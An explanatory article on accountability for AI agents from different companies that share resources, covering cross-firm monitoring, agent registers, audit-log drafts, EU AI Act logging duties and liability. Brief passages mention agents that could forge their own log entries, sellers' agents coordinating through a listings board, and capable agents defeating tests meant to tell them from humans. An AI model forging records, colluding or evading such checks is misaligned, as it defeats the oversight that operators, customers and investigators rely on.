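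A company may see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that involves other companies' agents. On the shared cluster, each firm's agent could stay within its own network traffic limit while the three together slow everything down. Reid and colleagues propose that participants report incidents to one another and that the shared framework monitor all the agents together. This need not expose everyone's data. They cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. In the open tier, no platform sits between the agents, so nobody can monitor them all together.

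The framework mainly shows who could act on a problem and where nobody can. Reid and colleagues selected the controls from existing research and practice and did not test them, so the framework doesn't show how well they work. The government commissioned the report, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action.

### A purchase above the limit

One of the framework's constructed examples shows how authority can change on one side of a deal without the other side knowing. A company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware on an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own sales agent. The company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation takes several days because of server maintenance.

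Partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order. Here the seller has a commitment from the buyer's agent, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

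Reid and colleagues suggest that the buyer's agent ask for confirmation before it commits, and that the marketplace give buyers a cooling-off period. They also recommend that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before a deal becomes final. Any of these could have caught the mistake, but each slows trade, and a seller has to hold the goods during a cooling-off period.

The seller could instead ask the buyer's system for the agent's current limit, but that would reveal how much the buyer is willing to pay, which a buyer wants to keep private during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues describe a solution to a similar problem, in which an agent proves that it has sufficient funds without disclosing the balance. The buyer's system could likewise confirm that the agent may accept the agreed price without revealing the limit. It would have to restrict the number of these queries, or a seller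 could find the limit by trying one price after another.

### Identifiers and registers

Much of the current discussion goes back to a conference paper from June 2024. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways to increase it:

- Agent identifiers show whether an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one.
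- Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens.
- Activity logs keep a record for later.

An identifier can cover an agent's actions, such as a request to a booking site, as well as the generated text and pictures that a watermark covers. This matters between companies because the company that operates an agent can generally see all its outputs, but a service that the agent contacts sees only the requests it receives. However, an agent's identifier might not lead anyone to its subagents. Chan and colleagues point out that there were no methods for determining when one agent had created another.

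They called for further study of the measures, and of their effects on privacy and the concentration of power, rather than immediate adoption. Two years later, in September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announced a memo with firmer, though non-binding, recommendations. The memo calls for standardised agent IDs, model registries and other infrastructure for attribution. It also calls for tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance. It came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution that brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*.

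A register of models would not be enough to show who controls a shared resource. As Chan and colleagues note, two agents built on the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their instructions. The three firms' agents might all run on one model, so the register would need an entry for each agent. On the cluster, it could work as follows:

1. The delivery firm registers its agent with an identifier, the name of the responsible company and a public key for checking signatures.
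2. The agent signs its request to stop a server.
3. The cluster looks up the identifier, checks the signature and confirms that the registration is still valid.
4. The cluster applies its own rules to decide whether this company's agents may stop that server.

The register covers only the first three steps. It shows who is responsible for the agent, but the firms still have to agree on the rules in the fourth step.

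Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares such a register to the system that tracks ships' positions, ownership and past routes. Ship tracking shows that competitors can share such a system. But a register of agents would go out of date much faster, because a ship takes months or years to build, while an agent can start ten copies of itself in a minute.

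Part of such a scheme already works for payments. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, which lets the merchant and the customer's and merchant's banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase with a customer's card. These parties already belonged to one payment network with common rules, which probably helps. Companies sharing a server or a codebase usually lack such a network.

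### A common format for audit records

A register identifies the parties, but an investigator also has to join their logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe a way to do this in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

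Under the proposal, each participant records its own part:

1. The user's software records the request and any approvals.
2. Each agent records its actions and the work it passes on.
3. Each outside service records what it did.
4. Every request carries a shared audit context, which includes an identifier for the whole job, references to earlier events, and the names of the acting party and the party it acts for.
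5. An auditor later collects the records with the same identifier and reconstructs the order of events.

If the user's agent recorded that it asked for the cheapest fare and the agency's agent recorded that it asked the airline for any seat, the auditor would know where the limit was dropped. If the agency and the airline recorded different requests, the auditor would at least know which handoff to investigate. No single company would need access to all the logs while the agents were working.

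The proposal also assumes that authority can change during a job, and it includes a record for each change. In the hardware purchase, such a record could show the marketplace that the buyer had lowered the limit before the deal closed. The record would not have prevented the deal, because Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system for investigations after the event and left real-time enforcement out of scope.

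A participant can still leave something out of its own records or write a false entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore recommend keeping the records separately from the agent. They also allow an agent to keep its own store and send copies to the agents it deals with, though this requires more trust in the agent's operator. Independent logs, which are optional in the proposal, can make it harder to deny a record later, much as outside copies protect the hash chains described earlier.

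The draft *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a single log format with required fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. Another draft, *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), has the log's operator sign each entry so that an agent can't forge its own history. This protects against a dishonest agent, but everyone then has to trust the operator.

| Draft | Latest version | Expires |
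|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | 7 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Hood | May 2026 | 27 November 2026 |

All three are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed or replaced, and the IETF advises citing them only as work in progress. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF's process yet. If the three firms on the cluster each adopted a different format, an investigator would have to translate between the formats before joining the logs.

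### What the law requires companies to log

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements, but most companies don't have to comply with them yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

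None of these articles expressly requires a record of which agent held authority. Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as finding situations that may create a risk, but it lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must identify the people who checked the result, which is closer to a record of responsibility. A regulator might argue that a log without agents' names can't serve its purpose, but the text doesn't settle the point.

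The Act also wouldn't cover many shared resources. For example, agents that manage servers for an online shop are probably not high-risk systems. Even where the duties apply, each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, and the articles don't require those logs to match another company's. Sharif presents the draft log format as a response to the Act's requirements, but a company could meet them with another format.

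Financial rules come closer to requiring a record of who had authority. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive as requiring that transactions be attributable, authorised and auditable. A log entry containing only "payment executed" does not show who approved the payment or which agents passed on the instruction.

### Liability when several companies' agents cause harm

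Srinivasan argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that current liability rules assume one AI system with an identifiable developer and a person who authorised it to act. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act similarly assigns duties to providers and deployers.

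Suppose company X's agent receives a task and chooses company Y's agent to do part of it, and Y's agent calls one from company Z. No person chose this combination. If the agents together cause a customer to lose $90,000, Srinivasan sees a problem with each of three familiar legal routes:

- Product liability has rules for components, but they assume that a manufacturer selected the parts beforehand. Here X's agent selected them while it was working.
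- An employer can be liable for an employee's acts, but this depends on a principal who authorised them. The chain of authorisation breaks when agents delegate across companies on their own.
- Several wrongdoers can share liability for one harm, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of each handoff, the customer may be unable to provide it.

The first two points can be challenged. AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it seems to deny the defence to all three companies. X also decided to let its agent choose partners, and a court could hold X responsible for that decision even if X never saw the final list. Companies that work together regularly can divide liability by contract, and Reid and colleagues include this division among the terms of a federated agreement. But a contract between X, Y and Z doesn't bind the customer,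 and companies whose agents met by chance won't have one.

The point about evidence is stronger, because AB 316 removes an excuse but does not supply a record. Srinivasan therefore proposes mandatory logging at every handoff, a verifiable link from each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The choice of rule affects how much evidence the customer needs:

| Rule | What happens to the $90,000 loss |
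|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The customer can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek contributions from the others |
| Proportional fault | Each company pays its own share, so someone has to determine the shares |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's developer | X has the main responsibility unless it can show otherwise |

Proportional fault depends most on detailed logs. The presumption would give X a strong reason to keep them, since X would need evidence to shift the blame. The presumption could also lead X to avoid small suppliers that can't afford good records or pay their share.

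Logs would not resolve every case. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor. A court could have a perfect record of such a case and still lack a basis for dividing the loss.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more optimistic than Srinivasan about existing law, and finds useful principles in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others and already deals with authority, loyalty and delegation. But Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret, and concludes that governing these agents requires new technical and legal infrastructure. Kolt and Srinivasan therefore disagree mostly about how much of the existing law can remain.

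*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, mentions another proposal, safe harbours that reduce liability for deployers who log and disclose their agents' activity. This would encourage logging, but the customer who lost $90,000 might recover less because the company had kept good records. A safer version would reduce fines and leave compensation unchanged.

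### Private information and power over the register

A shared log can reveal a lot even if it omits the content of messages. The delivery firm could use the timing and number of requests on the cluster to estimate the shop's sales and find out when the shop is preparing a release. The records in the flight example would show where a person travelled and how much they paid. A public register could also help competitors coordinate, as the sellers' agents in Anthropic's market did by reading the listings board.

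Companies can limit this exposure by keeping their own records and releasing only those that belong to a particular incident, as Kühlewind and Birkholz's design would allow. However, a company may refuse or delay when an investigator asks for them. The companies could therefore agree in advance on which incidents require disclosure and who may see the records.

Whoever runs a register that everyone needs can also exclude people from it. If the cluster accepts only registered agents, removing the delivery firm from the register would shut its agents out. This is especially worrying if the register's operator also sells agents. Chan and colleagues had a related concern, as they expected companies that provide access to agents to gain substantial power.

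Dividing the register between several issuers would reduce the power of any one operator, but it would also make credentials harder to withdraw. Reid and colleagues write that without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems compensate by making credentials expire quickly, which suits agents on short tasks better than agents that run for months.

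Agents could also distort a register. If a register ranked agents by reputation, using reports from other agents, one operator could create several identities and have them recommend one another. This is known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or about 88 each. Many of those agents may have been harmless, but anyone who counted them as independent sources would have greatly overestimated the number of people behind them.

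Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a person or organisation and allowing each person only one root credential. Reports from agents with the same owner would then count as one. But this worsens the privacy problem, because someone has to verify people's identities, perhaps with official documents. The verifier could keep the names private and tell other participants only whether two agents have the same owner.

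### Agents that never register

A voluntary register covers only the agents whose owners choose to join. Commercial platforms can issue identities to the agents they host but have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. A person who runs an open-source agent at home has no comparable issuer. Owners with more to hide also have less reason to register, so a register may work best for the agents that cause the least concern.

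Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically gives websites free certificates and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They suggest a standards body with government funding could be best placed to organise an equivalent for agents, but none has taken this on. A free service would remove the cost of registering, but it would not give dishonest owners a reason to register.

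The owner of a shared resource can use registration to control access before everyone has joined. The three firms could let registered agents change the cluster, allow unregistered ones only to read public information, and block everything else. This works because the cluster can require a credential before it accepts a change. Controlling access is harder on a public website, since agents can use the same pages as human customers, and Reid and colleagues note that capable agents increasingly defeat the tests meant to distinguish them from humans.
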